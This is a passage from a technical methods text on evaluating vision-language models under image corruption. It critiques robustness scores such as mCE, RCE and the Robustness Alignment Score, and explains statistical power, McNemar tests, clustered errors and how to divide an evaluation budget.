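Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as the reference model, while Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy, which on MMBench is Gemma-3-12B. The next table compares their mCE with a much simpler figure, each model's clean error as a percentage of Gemma's. This ratio and the mean drops are calculated from their results.

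| Model | Clean error relative to Gemma | mCE | Mean drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.3% | 62.9% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 1.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 2.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 78.2% | 79.2% | 2.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.1% | 81.2% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 2.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93.2% | 98.3% | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 2.8 |

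For five of the eight models other than Gemma, mCE is within 1.5 points of the model's error on clean images as a percentage of Gemma's. Most of the 133 conditions do little harm, so the errors a model already makes on clean images make up most of its error under corruption. Qwen3-VL-30B's error rises from 9.3% on clean images to an average of about 11% under corruption, and Gemma's rises from 14.7% to about 17.5%, so the ratio between them barely changes.

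A low mCE therefore doesn't mean that a model resists corruption. InternVL3.5-8B has a much lower mCE than Gemma, yet it loses more accuracy when the images are damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. On this measure, InternVL3.5-8B would score roughly 117%, worse than Gemma. The ratio becomes erratic, though, for any corruption that barely lowers the reference model's accuracy.

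### Relative corruption error

Relative corruption error (RCE) is the drop as a share of the visual gain. With $A_\varnothing$ for the no-image baseline,

$$\mathrm{RCE}_c = \frac{A_0 - A_c}{A_0 - A_\varnothing}\times 100\%$$

An RCE of 0% means the corruption did not lower the model's score, and 100% means the model does no better than it would with no image. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B has a visual gain of 48.2 points and loses 30.2 points under the strongest "upsample", so its RCE is 63%, meaning the corruption removed almost two thirds of what the images contributed.

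This works well when the visual gain is large, but Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain on MMMU-Pro is only 7.1 points. The paper states that it used 532 MMMU-Pro questions, but its published percentages fit 324 (no whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives this model's clean accuracy of 31.5%). If 324 is right, the visual gain amounts to 23 questions.

The strongest elastic transform and the strongest "upsample" each lower this model's accuracy by 7.4 points, or 24 questions, which gives an RCE of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call both conditions "truly adversarial" because their RCE exceeds 100%, but that label depends on a single question. If the model had guessed five more answers correctly without the image, the RCE would be 133%, and with five fewer it would be 86%.

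Averaged over all conditions, Qwen3-VL-4B's RCE on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, meaning corruption improved its accuracy. The gain is about half a point, or one or two questions. The same gain on MMBench would give an RCE of −1%.

A tester should publish the drop and the visual gain next to every RCE, and preferably leave the ratio out when the visual gain is below about 20 points.

### The worst condition and the share of bad ones

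An average can hide a few very bad conditions, so Saxena and colleagues also report the worst-case drop, $\max_c (A_0 - A_c)$. On MMBench, for example, Molmo2-8B has the third-smallest mean drop of the nine models but the largest worst-case drop, 33.9 points.

The entire worst-case ranking on MMBench comes from the strongest "upsample", the operation that may have cropped the pictures. Without "upsample", the strongest elastic transform is the worst condition for every model, Qwen3-VL-4B falls from first place to seventh, and Gemma-3-12B rises from seventh to second. A maximum over many conditions also tends to be too high by chance.

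The severe-failure rate, the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, is less sensitive to any one operation. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, the rate is 9.8% (13 of the 133 conditions).

But a tenth of clean accuracy is a different number of points on each dataset. For Gemma-3-12B, it is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 on MMMU-Pro, where losing 11 questions is enough to count as a severe failure. The model's severe-failure rate is 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although its mean drop is about the same on both (2.8 and 2.6 points). A threshold in points, based on how large a drop is acceptable in the application, would be easier to interpret.

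### When damage raises accuracy

Some drops are negative, meaning the model scores higher on the corrupted images. Xing and colleagues call this the visual-quality paradox. They argue that the best image for a model isn't always the one that looks best to people, and they built a module that exploits this. It adjusts the balance of coarse and fine detail before the image reaches the encoder and retrains the encoder's first layers. Average accuracy rose on all their datasets, which supports their argument, but the retraining may account for part of the gain.

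In VLM-RobustBench, the average gains are tiny. On MMBench, the weakest Gaussian noise and some darkening raise accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869. Saxena and colleagues say these gains may be random variation and draw no firm conclusion from them.

Qwen3-VL-4B gives a more striking result on MMMU-Pro, where it scores above its clean accuracy in 74% of the conditions. All 133 comparisons use the same clean run, so this is weaker evidence for the paradox than it appears. If the model missed two or three questions in that run that it would normally get right, nearly every harmless corruption would appear to help.

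The mean drop should include negative drops at their actual values. A harmless corruption produces small gains and small losses by chance, which should cancel in the average. Counting the gains as zero would bias the mean drop upwards.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

Accuracy counts only the option that a model chooses. A VLM also assigns a probability to each option, and Sui and colleagues use these probabilities in BENCH-C's Robustness Alignment Score (RAS). It has two ingredients:

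$$C = \left|\mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - p_{\max}\right|, \qquad S = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

$C$ is the gap between the probability of the chosen option, $p_{\max}$, and the ideal value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $S$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $K$ options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares). With $\Delta$ for the value on the damaged image minus the value on the clean one, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

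$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The first term rewards confidence that fits the facts better. The second adds a penalty if the fit gets worse while the model becomes more decisive, and the third reduces the reward if the fit improves while the model becomes less decisive. The table gives four invented cases, each with four options. The three options not chosen share the remaining probability equally.

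| Clean image | Damaged image | Effect on accuracy | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | Right, 55% | None | −0.35 |
| Right, 55% | Wrong, 90% | Loss | −0.69 |
| Wrong, 90% | Right, 55% | Gain | +0.21 |
| Wrong, 55% | Right, 90% | Gain | +0.45 |

RAS can fall even when accuracy rises, as Sui and colleagues report for mild corruptions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, each with 90% probability. Mild noise lowers those probabilities to 80% and turns two wrong answers into right ones, where the chosen option has 50% probability both before and after. Accuracy rises by 2 points, but the average RAS is −0.05.

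Such gains must be limited to particular conditions, because all 13 models lose accuracy on average, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. The hidden weakening is also small beside the visible losses. Answers that stay right make up 40% of all comparisons and have an average RAS of −0.019, while answers that go from right to wrong make up 12% and average −0.709. Multiplied out, the lost answers contribute −0.085 to the overall average of −0.080, and the weakened but still correct ones only −0.008. (Answers that go from wrong to right offset part of the loss.)

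RAS also adds little to a ranking of models. Eight of the 13 models rank the same by RAS as by mean drop, and none moves by more than two places. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy under corruption (55.2%) but the worst RAS. It also has the largest mean drop, so the simpler score already shows the contrast between its accuracy and its robustness.

Comparing RAS between models is risky because some models tend to give more extreme probabilities than others. If a right answer at 95% becomes a wrong answer at 95%, the RAS is −0.90. If both probabilities are 60%, the RAS is only −0.20, even though the model has lost the same answer. Sui and colleagues warn that the probabilities aren't comparable across model families, and say their rankings shouldn't replace a leaderboard.

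They also find that corruption lowers RAS on questions that a model first answered correctly and raises it on those it first got wrong. For five models this holds in all 95 conditions. Even random changes in the answers would tend to produce some of this pattern, because only right answers can become wrong and only wrong answers can become right.

Many commercial models don't provide their option probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model picks each option. In a check on 100 questions with Qwen3-VL-Plus, this gave an RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from the model's actual probabilities. Repeating the questions multiplies the cost of the test.

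### Matching the score to the claim

Ranking models by accuracy under corruption suits readers who are choosing one to use, while ranking by mean drop suits those studying stability. A paper that reports mCE for comparison with earlier work should also report the clean error ratio beside it.

Showing how much corruption reduces accuracy requires the mean drop in points for each corruption family, along with clean accuracy and the no-image baseline. RCE is useful for comparing two datasets whose images matter to different degrees, provided the visual gain is large on both.

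To predict how a model will perform in use, the tester should average its accuracy under corruption, weighting each condition by how often users meet it, and also report the share of conditions in which accuracy falls below what the product can tolerate. RAS is worth the extra work if the product acts on the model's confidence, for example by asking a blind user to take another photograph when the model is unsure. VRE as published suits none of these purposes, because its result can change depending on which models are tested.

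A paper should include a file with the accuracy for every model and condition, whichever score it puts first. For nine models and 133 conditions, that is about 1,200 numbers, and readers who prefer another score can calculate it from them.

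## How many questions does one comparison need?

A drop measured on 869 questions would come out slightly differently on another 869. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection of possible questions. The tester wants the drop for the whole collection, but the sample gives only an estimate. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. About 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it, a distance called the margin from here on.

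### The standard error of a drop

In a paired test, the standard error follows from the harmful and helpful flips. Give each question a value of 1 if its answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average of these values, $h - b$, where $h$ is the share of harmful flips and $b$ the share of helpful ones. The average of the squared values is $h + b$, because 1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, so for $n$ questions

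$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h + b - (h-b)^2}{n}}$$

Two models can have the same drop with different margins. On 1,000 questions, 80 harmful and 30 helpful flips give a 5-point drop with a margin of 2.0 points, while 50 harmful flips and no helpful ones give the same drop with a margin of 1.4 points.

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, reports average flip rates for each severity level. The margins below are calculated from the MMBench rates and apply to one model tested under one condition on 869 questions.

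| Severity | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Drop and margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.79% | 1.05% | 0.74 ± 1.1 |
| Mid | 3.37% | 1.49% | 1.88 ± 1.5 |
| High | 6.33% | 1.78% | 4.55 ± 1.9 |

At low severity, the true drop could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.9 points, so a typical mild corruption may do no harm, or more than twice the measured harm.

The formula needs flip rates as shares of all questions, but papers don't always make the denominator clear. For Qwen3-VL-8B under low-severity glass blur, Saxena and colleagues report a harmful flip rate of 11.7% in one table and 10.6% in another. The 11.7% is probably a share of only the questions the model answered correctly on clean images, because 10.6% is about 90% of 11.7% and the model's clean accuracy is 90.2%.

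Without pairing, the margins would be much wider. If the clean and damaged images used two separate sets of 869 questions, the margin at low severity would be about 3.1 points instead of 1.1. Reducing it to 1.1 would take more than seven times as many questions.

### Detecting a small drop

Saxena and colleagues call a corruption benign if it lowers accuracy by at most 1 point. A single condition with 869 questions is too small to measure a drop that precisely. A corruption that truly lowers accuracy by 1.5 points would still pass as benign about one time in five.

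To plan a test, the tester chooses the smallest drop worth detecting, $\delta$, and the chance of detecting it, called the power. The usual choice is 80%. If the test calls a drop significant when its 95% interval excludes zero, the number of questions needed is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{h + b - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 0.84 is the value from the normal curve that gives 80% power. With the average flip rates from MMBench, this works out as follows:

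| Answers that flip either way | Questions to detect a 1-point drop | Questions to detect a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.84% (low severity) | 2,200 | 550 |
| 4.86% (mid) | 3,800 | 950 |
| 8.11% (high) | 6,400 | 1,600 |

Detecting a drop half as large requires about four times as many questions. For a drop of the same size, strong corruptions need larger samples because they change more answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, though their drops are usually larger. With 869 questions, a mild corruption with a true drop of 1 point would give a significant result only about 42% of the time.

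A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a corruption is harmless. A tester can claim that only if the whole interval lies below the limit. If a corruption turns 1.05% of the answers from right to wrong and another 1.05% from wrong to right, leaving accuracy unchanged, the tester needs about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below 1 point.

### McNemar's test

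McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a paired drop could be due to chance. It ignores every question whose answer stayed right or stayed wrong, since these don't show which way the corruption pushes. If the corruption has no effect on accuracy, each remaining flip is equally likely to be harmful or helpful, like the toss of a coin. With $H$ harmful and $B$ helpful flips, the test statistic is

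$$\chi^2 = \frac{(H-B)^2}{H+B}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The low-severity averages correspond to about 16 harmful and 9 helpful flips on 869 questions, which gives 49/25, or 1.96. The high-severity averages correspond to about 55 and 15, which gives 22.9.

For small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. With 25 flips, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 happens by chance 23% of the time (the p-value). To be significant, the split would have to be at least 18 to 7, a drop of 1.3 points. With five flips or fewer, no split is significant, because even five harmful flips and no helpful ones give a p-value of 6%.

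### Tests with very few flips

The formula for the standard error relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked how well this works on small tests by simulating thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain.

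For a single model's accuracy, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the accuracy. Common statistics software calculates both.

A corruption test can run into the same problem with far more than 100 questions, because only the flips carry information about the drop. Suppose light JPEG compression changes none of 869 answers. The standard error is zero, but another 869 questions might well include a flip or two. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over the shares of harmful flips, helpful flips and unchanged answers gives a drop of 0, plus or minus about 0.34 points.

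Some published tests are much smaller. In *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues compared four pairs of VLMs. One model in each pair had extra training to make it more helpful or harmless. They report using 50 questions per dataset for one pair and 10 for the other three, and they warn that accuracy differences of 0.1 are within the noise.

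Mireku and colleagues' most detailed comparison covers two versions of InternVL2.5, which they tested on 50 questions. On GQA questions under mild defocus blur, the version with extra training scores 0.50 and the original scores 0.20. Under the strongest blur, the version with extra training scores 0.30 and the original scores 0.50. They call this a striking reversal and suggest that the version with extra training uses its knowledge of language to fill gaps in a slightly blurred picture, but guesses wrongly when the blur is severe.

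The original model's accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.50 as the blur gets stronger, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the sample was too small. All 24 accuracies in this comparison are multiples of 0.1. With 50 questions, accuracy would change in steps of 0.02 and only about a fifth of the scores would be multiples of 0.1, so the corrupted runs probably used 10 questions. The gap under mild blur would then be three questions, and McNemar's exact test could not give a p-value below 0.25. If the runs used 50 questions, the gap would be 15 questions and would be significant whichever questions each model got right.

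### Comparing the drops of two models

To find out which of two models is more accurate on damaged images, the tester can use McNemar's test again, this time counting the questions that only one of the models got right. Comparing their drops is harder because each drop has its own error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' flips, question by question. If the flips are unrelated and equally frequent, the comparison needs twice as many questions as measuring a single drop. Detecting a 1-point gap between two drops would then take about 4,400 questions at low-severity flip rates and 12,400 at high-severity rates. Miller points out that scores on the same questions usually correlate, even between unrelated models, which lowers these numbers. Flips may correlate less than scores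 do, so measuring $r$ is safer than assuming it.

The drops under low-severity glass blur on MMBench show which differences 869 questions can detect. The margins are calculated from the published drops and harmful flip rates.

| Model | Drop and margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 6.3 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0 ± 2.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7 ± 2.7 |

All three drops are clearly real. If the flips are unrelated, the gap between Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B is 0.7 ± 2.9 points, so either model could be more robust. The gap between Molmo2-8B and Gemma-3-12B is 4.4 ± 3.4 points, large enough to rank them under this condition.

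A significant drop for one model but not for another doesn't show that the two models differ, though people often conclude that it does. With a margin of 1.5 points on each, a drop of 1.9 is significant and a drop of 1.0 isn't, but the gap between them is 0.9 ± 2.1, which isn't significant.

### What fixed seeds leave to chance

Saxena and colleagues write that their corruptions are deterministic, so unexpected results reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance". But fixing the random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices, removes only the randomness in the corruption. Every measured drop in performance still depends on which questions were chosen.

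The 869 questions are a random sample of MMBench's 4,329, drawn with seed 42. Seed 43 would have produced a different sample, and nearly every drop would have changed. If a claim covers only those 4,329 questions, the margin narrows slightly, from 1.1 points to 1.0, because the sample includes a fifth of them.

The noise adds little further uncertainty. Saxena and colleagues give each question its own seed, so the 869 questions have 869 different noise patterns. Another set of patterns would change some borderline answers, but the standard error already includes this as part of the variation between questions.

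Some models also sample their output at random, so they may give two different answers to the same question about the same clean image. In VLM-RobustBench, the two "Thinking" models do this, while the nine main models always produce their most probable output. A tester who compares one run on clean images with one run on corrupted images would count these random changes as flips. Running the clean images twice shows how many flips occur without any corruption.

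If there are many questions, the tester can ask each one several times and average the scores. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

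Miller advises against making a model's output less random just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Forcing it to give its most probable answer turns a 51% chance of being right into guaranteed success and a 49% chance into guaranteed failure, which triples the variance between questions. A corruption test has a similar problem, since a tiny change in the image can change a borderline answer and be counted as a full flip.

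For models that answer without reasoning first, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the right answer instead. If that probability falls from 51% to 49%, the score for that question drops by 0.02. In his example with evenly spread difficulty, this reduces the variance of the accuracy score by two thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. However, the result is an average probability, and users see only the model's answers.

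### How many questions did VLM-RobustBench use?

Published percentages can reveal a sample size, since each must come from a whole number of correct answers. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's 31.5% is not the only clean accuracy that can't come from the stated 532 questions:

| Published accuracy | Closest results with 532 questions | Result with 324 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 31.5% | 167 right (31.4%) or 168 (31.6%) | 102 right (31.5%) |
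| 40.7% | 216 right (40.6%) or 217 (40.8%) | 132 right (40.7%) |
| 42.0% | 223 right (41.9%) or 224 (42.1%) | 136 right (42.0%) |

Two more of the nine accuracies, 33.0% and 37.3%, are impossible with 532 questions, while all nine are possible with 324. The drops in accuracy also point to 324. In the list of the most harmful corruptions for each model, the small drops on MMMU-Pro are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 points. These match losses of one to six questions out of 324, at 0.31 points per question. With 532 questions, each would be 0.19 points.

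For MMBench, the stated number of questions, 869, is only slightly off. The paper gives eight of Gemma-3-12B's drops to two decimal places, and all eight are possible with 853 questions, but none is possible with 869. For example, the published drop under the strongest "upsample" is 32.12%, which is 274 out of 853, but the closest possible values with 869 questions are 32.11% and 32.22%. Only about one in twelve two-decimal figures would fit 853 questions by chance, so eight matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

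This is an inference from rounded figures, and the paper doesn't mention leaving any questions out. The software may have skipped some that it couldn't load or score. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Saxena and colleagues reports the same headline drops but gives no sample sizes. A file of answers for each question would show whether any were skipped.

The difference hardly affects MMBench, where the margins grow by about 1%, but on MMMU-Pro they grow by 28%. A typical low-severity drop on MMMU-Pro is 0.4 ± 2.1 points with 324 questions, compared with ± 1.7 with 532. A corruption then counts as benign if the model loses at most three questions.

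Results for single subjects are even less certain. Saxena and colleagues list the MMMU-Pro subjects with the largest average drops, led by art (4.75 points), music (3.90) and economics (3.69). The sample covers 30 subjects, so each has about 11 questions if the total is 324, or 18 if it is 532. The average drop for art combines more than a thousand answers per question, from nine models under 133 conditions, but it depends on which few art questions were sampled. Bowyer and colleagues give a similar warning about large benchmarks made up of small sub-tasks.

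### Several questions about one image

The formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. Ishmam and colleagues have 16,000 questions on 3,000 images, or about 5.3 per image. If motion blur ruins one photograph, the model may get all five questions about it wrong, so five questions about one picture provide less evidence than five about different pictures.

The design effect measures this loss. If each image has $m$ questions and the flip values of two questions about the same image have a correlation of $\rho$,

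$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. This equals the actual number of questions if $\rho$ is 0 and the number of images if $\rho$ is 1.

Nobody has published $\rho$ for these VQA sets, but Miller's results for text suggest a range. He compared the usual standard error with the clustered standard error, which allows for groups of related questions. The clustered error was 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and three times as large on DROP, which has about 16 per passage. These ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.5 for accuracy. The correlation for drops in accuracy could be lower or higher.

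The table shows how much evidence would remain in three published sets. The set by Chen and colleagues has two parts, based on VQAv2 and GQA.

| Set | Questions | Questions per image | Equivalent if $\rho$ is 0.1 | Equivalent if $\rho$ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and colleagues | 16,000 | 5.3 | 11,200 | 7,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, VQAv2 | 26,300 | 5.3 | 18,400 | 11,500 |
| Chen and colleagues, GQA | 12,600 | 31.7 | 3,100 | 1,200 |

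The GQA part has only 398 images. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on questions about the same image, its 12,600 questions would provide about as much information as 1,200 questions on separate images. More questions about the same images would add almost no information.

After the run, the tester can calculate the clustered standard error without knowing $\rho$. Miller's formula for paired differences, applied to a drop, is

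$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{i \in j}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the flip value of question $i$ (1, −1 or 0), $\bar d$ is the drop, and $j$ runs over the images. The inner sum adds up the deviations for all questions about one image. If they point the same way, they accumulate before the squaring and raise the result. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals also fail on small datasets, so a set with a few dozen images needs a Bayesian model instead.

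Questions can also be related in other ways. MMBench's standard procedure is to ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time. If the 4,329 items include these copies, the sample in VLM-RobustBench contains some questions more than once, and the tester should group the copies in the same way.

### Testing 133 conditions

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one in twenty harmless corruptions. If all 133 conditions in VLM-RobustBench were harmless, about seven would look significant for each model, roughly half as drops and half as gains. False alarms also tend to occur together, because every condition uses the same questions and the same clean run.

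The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 133 tests, the p-value has to be below 0.04%, and the margin of a typical low-severity drop on MMBench grows from 1.1 to 2.0 points. In the example with 25 flips, at least 22 would have to be harmful. Detecting a 1-point drop with 80% power would then take about 5,500 questions instead of 2,200.

This protects against even one false alarm, which is more than a survey of many corruptions usually needs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep false alarms, on average, to at most 5% of the conditions reported as significant. The tester sorts the 133 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/133, the second with 0.05 × 2/133, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value below its limit and counts it and all those before it as significant. If 40 conditions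 pass, the limit for the last is 0.015, far less strict than Bonferroni's.

It also helps to decide in advance which few comparisons matter most. A team building a reading app could name motion blur, darkness and JPEG compression as its main tests, divide the 5% by three, and treat the other conditions as exploratory.

### The worst condition looks worse than it is

The largest of many measured drops is usually larger than the true drop, because the condition that produced it was often unlucky as well as harmful. Suppose all 42 low-severity corruptions were harmless on MMBench and each had the average number of flips. Each measured drop would then have a standard error of 0.57 points. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest drop would be on average 2.18 standard errors above zero, or about 1.25 points. All the conditions are compared with the same clean run, so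 their errors are positively correlated, which reduces this bias somewhat.

On MMBench, the worst drops at low severity range from 6.1 to 10.8 points, far too large to be due to chance. On MMMU-Pro, with 324 questions and 42 harmless conditions, the largest drop due to chance would be about 2.4 points. Qwen3-VL-4B's worst drop at low severity is 2.8 points, which by itself would be weak evidence of harm. But this drop occurs under glass blur, which is also the worst low-severity corruption on MMMU-Pro for the other eight models, so glass blur probably harms Qwen3-VL-4B too.

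The bias is small when one condition is much worse than the rest, and larger when several are close. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench, the strongest "upsample" lowers accuracy by 26.3 points and the strongest elastic transform by 25.8. Either could be the worst condition on another sample, so 26.3 is probably a little too high.

The tester can remove the bias by finding the worst condition on the first set of questions and then measuring its drop on new ones. MMBench has about 3,460 questions that Saxena and colleagues didn't use. Asking each one once with a clean image and once under the worst condition would add about 6,920 answers per model, roughly 6% of the 117,315 in the full run, which includes the clean and no-image runs. If no unused questions are left, the tester can split the original set in half, choose the worst condition on one half and report its drop on the other.

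### A worked plan

Suppose a team wants to detect a 2-point drop with 80% power in any of ten planned comparisons. A pilot run with a few hundred questions suggests that about 4.9% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A single comparison would need about 950 questions. Dividing the 5% significance level by ten replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and raises the number to 1,600. If the set has 5.3 questions per image and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect of 1.43 raises it to about 2,300 questions on 430 images.

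The flip rate from the pilot is uncertain. With 15 flips in 300 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and at 8% the plan would need almost 3,800 questions. The team can check the rate again halfway through the run and add questions if it is too high. This is safe as long as the decision depends only on the total number of flips. Adding questions because the drop is almost significant would produce more false alarms.

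## How should a fixed number of evaluations be divided?

An evaluation is one answer from one model to one question about one image. A tester with a fixed number of evaluations can use them to cover more questions, corruption types, severity levels or models, or to repeat random draws of the same corruption. Published sets differ widely in the number of evaluations they use per model.

| Set | Questions | Runs per question | Answers per model | Time at one answer per second |
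|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and colleagues | 16,000 | 70 conditions | 1,120,000 | 13 days |
| VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues | 1,401 (stated) | 133 conditions, clean, no image | 189,135 | 2.2 days |
| BENCH-C, Sui and colleagues | 849 | 95 conditions | 80,655 | 22 hours |
| M-VQA Challenge | 400 | 30 damaged copies, clean | 12,400 | 3.4 hours |

Every added model requires another full run. The ICML 2026 version of VLM-RobustBench tests 15 models, which means about 2.8 million answers if the question counts are unchanged. Some answers also take far more computing than others. Saxena and colleagues ask their nine main models for a single letter, but let the two "Thinking" models write up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. A budget that includes such models should be set in tokens or computing hours.

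The extra answers in the table's largest evaluation add little useful precision. If 15% of answers flip in the set by Ishmam and colleagues, and flips on questions about the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the margin for one condition is about 0.7 points. Keeping one question for each of the 3,000 images would raise the margin to 1.4 points and reduce the number of answers to 210,000. The six models in that study lose between 6.6 and 24.3 points on average, so the smaller set would be precise enough for most purposes.

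### Three sources of error in a mean drop

Take $n$ questions and run each under the same $m$ conditions. If both are random samples from larger collections, the variance of the mean drop has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{qc}^2}{nm}$$

The question term, $\sigma_q^2$, measures how much questions differ in average fragility. The corruption term, $\sigma_c^2$, measures how much conditions differ in average harm. The interaction term, $\sigma_{qc}^2$, covers the remaining variation, as when the model can't read a map label under blur but reads it easily after a hue shift.

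Adding conditions reduces the second and third terms but not the first. If the 869 MMBench questions happen to include too many with small print, the set is too fragile whether it is tested under one condition or 133. Averaging over nine models doesn't remove this error either, because all nine answer the same questions.

Nobody has published these components for a VQA set, but the MMBench results give rough values. About 5% of answers flip in an average graded condition, so $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{qc}^2$ is about 0.05. Suppose the questions account for a fifth of this. Judging from the published drops for Qwen3-VL-4B, the standard deviation between conditions is roughly 4 points. The table gives the resulting standard errors, in points, for two designs that each use about 115,500 answers, not counting the clean and no-image runs.

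| Source of error | 133 conditions, 869 questions | 30 conditions, 3,850 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Choice of conditions | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Interaction | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All three combined | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The better design depends on the claim. For a claim about corruptions in general, the longer list is better because the choice of conditions matters. If the claim covers only the listed conditions, the row for that choice no longer applies, and the standard error is 0.34 for the first design and 0.17 for the second.

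### 133 conditions or 30

The shorter list has a larger advantage when each condition needs its own result. With 3,850 questions, the margin of error for a typical mild corruption shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5 points, and the chance of detecting a true 1-point drop rises from 42% to about 96%. The tester also has fewer comparisons to correct for. MMBench has enough questions for this sample, but the gain would be smaller if the sample includes reordered copies of the same questions.

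Testing only 30 conditions leaves out some of the 49 corruption types. Qwen3-VL-4B loses more than 10 points in only three of the 133 conditions, and a random choice of 30 would miss all three 46% of the time.

A tester with a good description of how the conditions differ can choose among them better than at random. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies a similar problem, how to choose a few datasets that rank models much as a larger collection does. One of its methods repeatedly picks the dataset least like those already picked. This preserved rankings better than random choice for time-series classification but had little benefit for recommender systems, probably because the available descriptions left out the dataset properties that separate the models. Family names alone may also be poor descriptions of corruptions.

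Past scores can also guide the choice of corruptions, but this requires scores from many models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) picks a few benchmarks to predict the scores on the rest. With only a tenth of the models to learn from, one method explained 92% of the variation in scores on MMLU, a large text benchmark, but only 14% on a merged collection of benchmarks, the same as random choice. VLM-RobustBench has results for at most 15 models, so choosing dissimilar corruptions is safer than relying on a formula fitted to those scores.

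### Giving each image only some of the conditions

In an incomplete design, the tester runs each question under a different subset of the conditions and balances the subsets so that every condition gets the same number of questions. The table compares this design with the two above, using the same assumed components.

| Design | Questions per condition | Margin for one mild condition | Margin for the mean drop over the listed conditions |
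|---|---|---|---|
| 133 conditions, all on the same 869 questions | 869 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 conditions, all on the same 3,850 questions | 3,850 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 133 conditions, 30 for each of 3,850 questions | 868 | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

The incomplete design keeps the full list and halves the margin of error for the mean drop. It requires about 3,000 more clean answers, less than 3% of the budget, because each question needs a clean run.

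If each question gets only some of the corruptions, the conditions are no longer all tested on the same questions. The tester can keep severity levels comparable by assigning whole corruption types, so that a question with motion blur gets all three levels of it. With ten of the 42 graded types per question, any two types, such as rain and pixelation, share only about 200 questions. Their accuracy drops are still comparable on average, since each is measured against the clean answers to that type's own questions, but their raw accuracies could differ because one type got harder questions. The assignment should be random and the same for every model.

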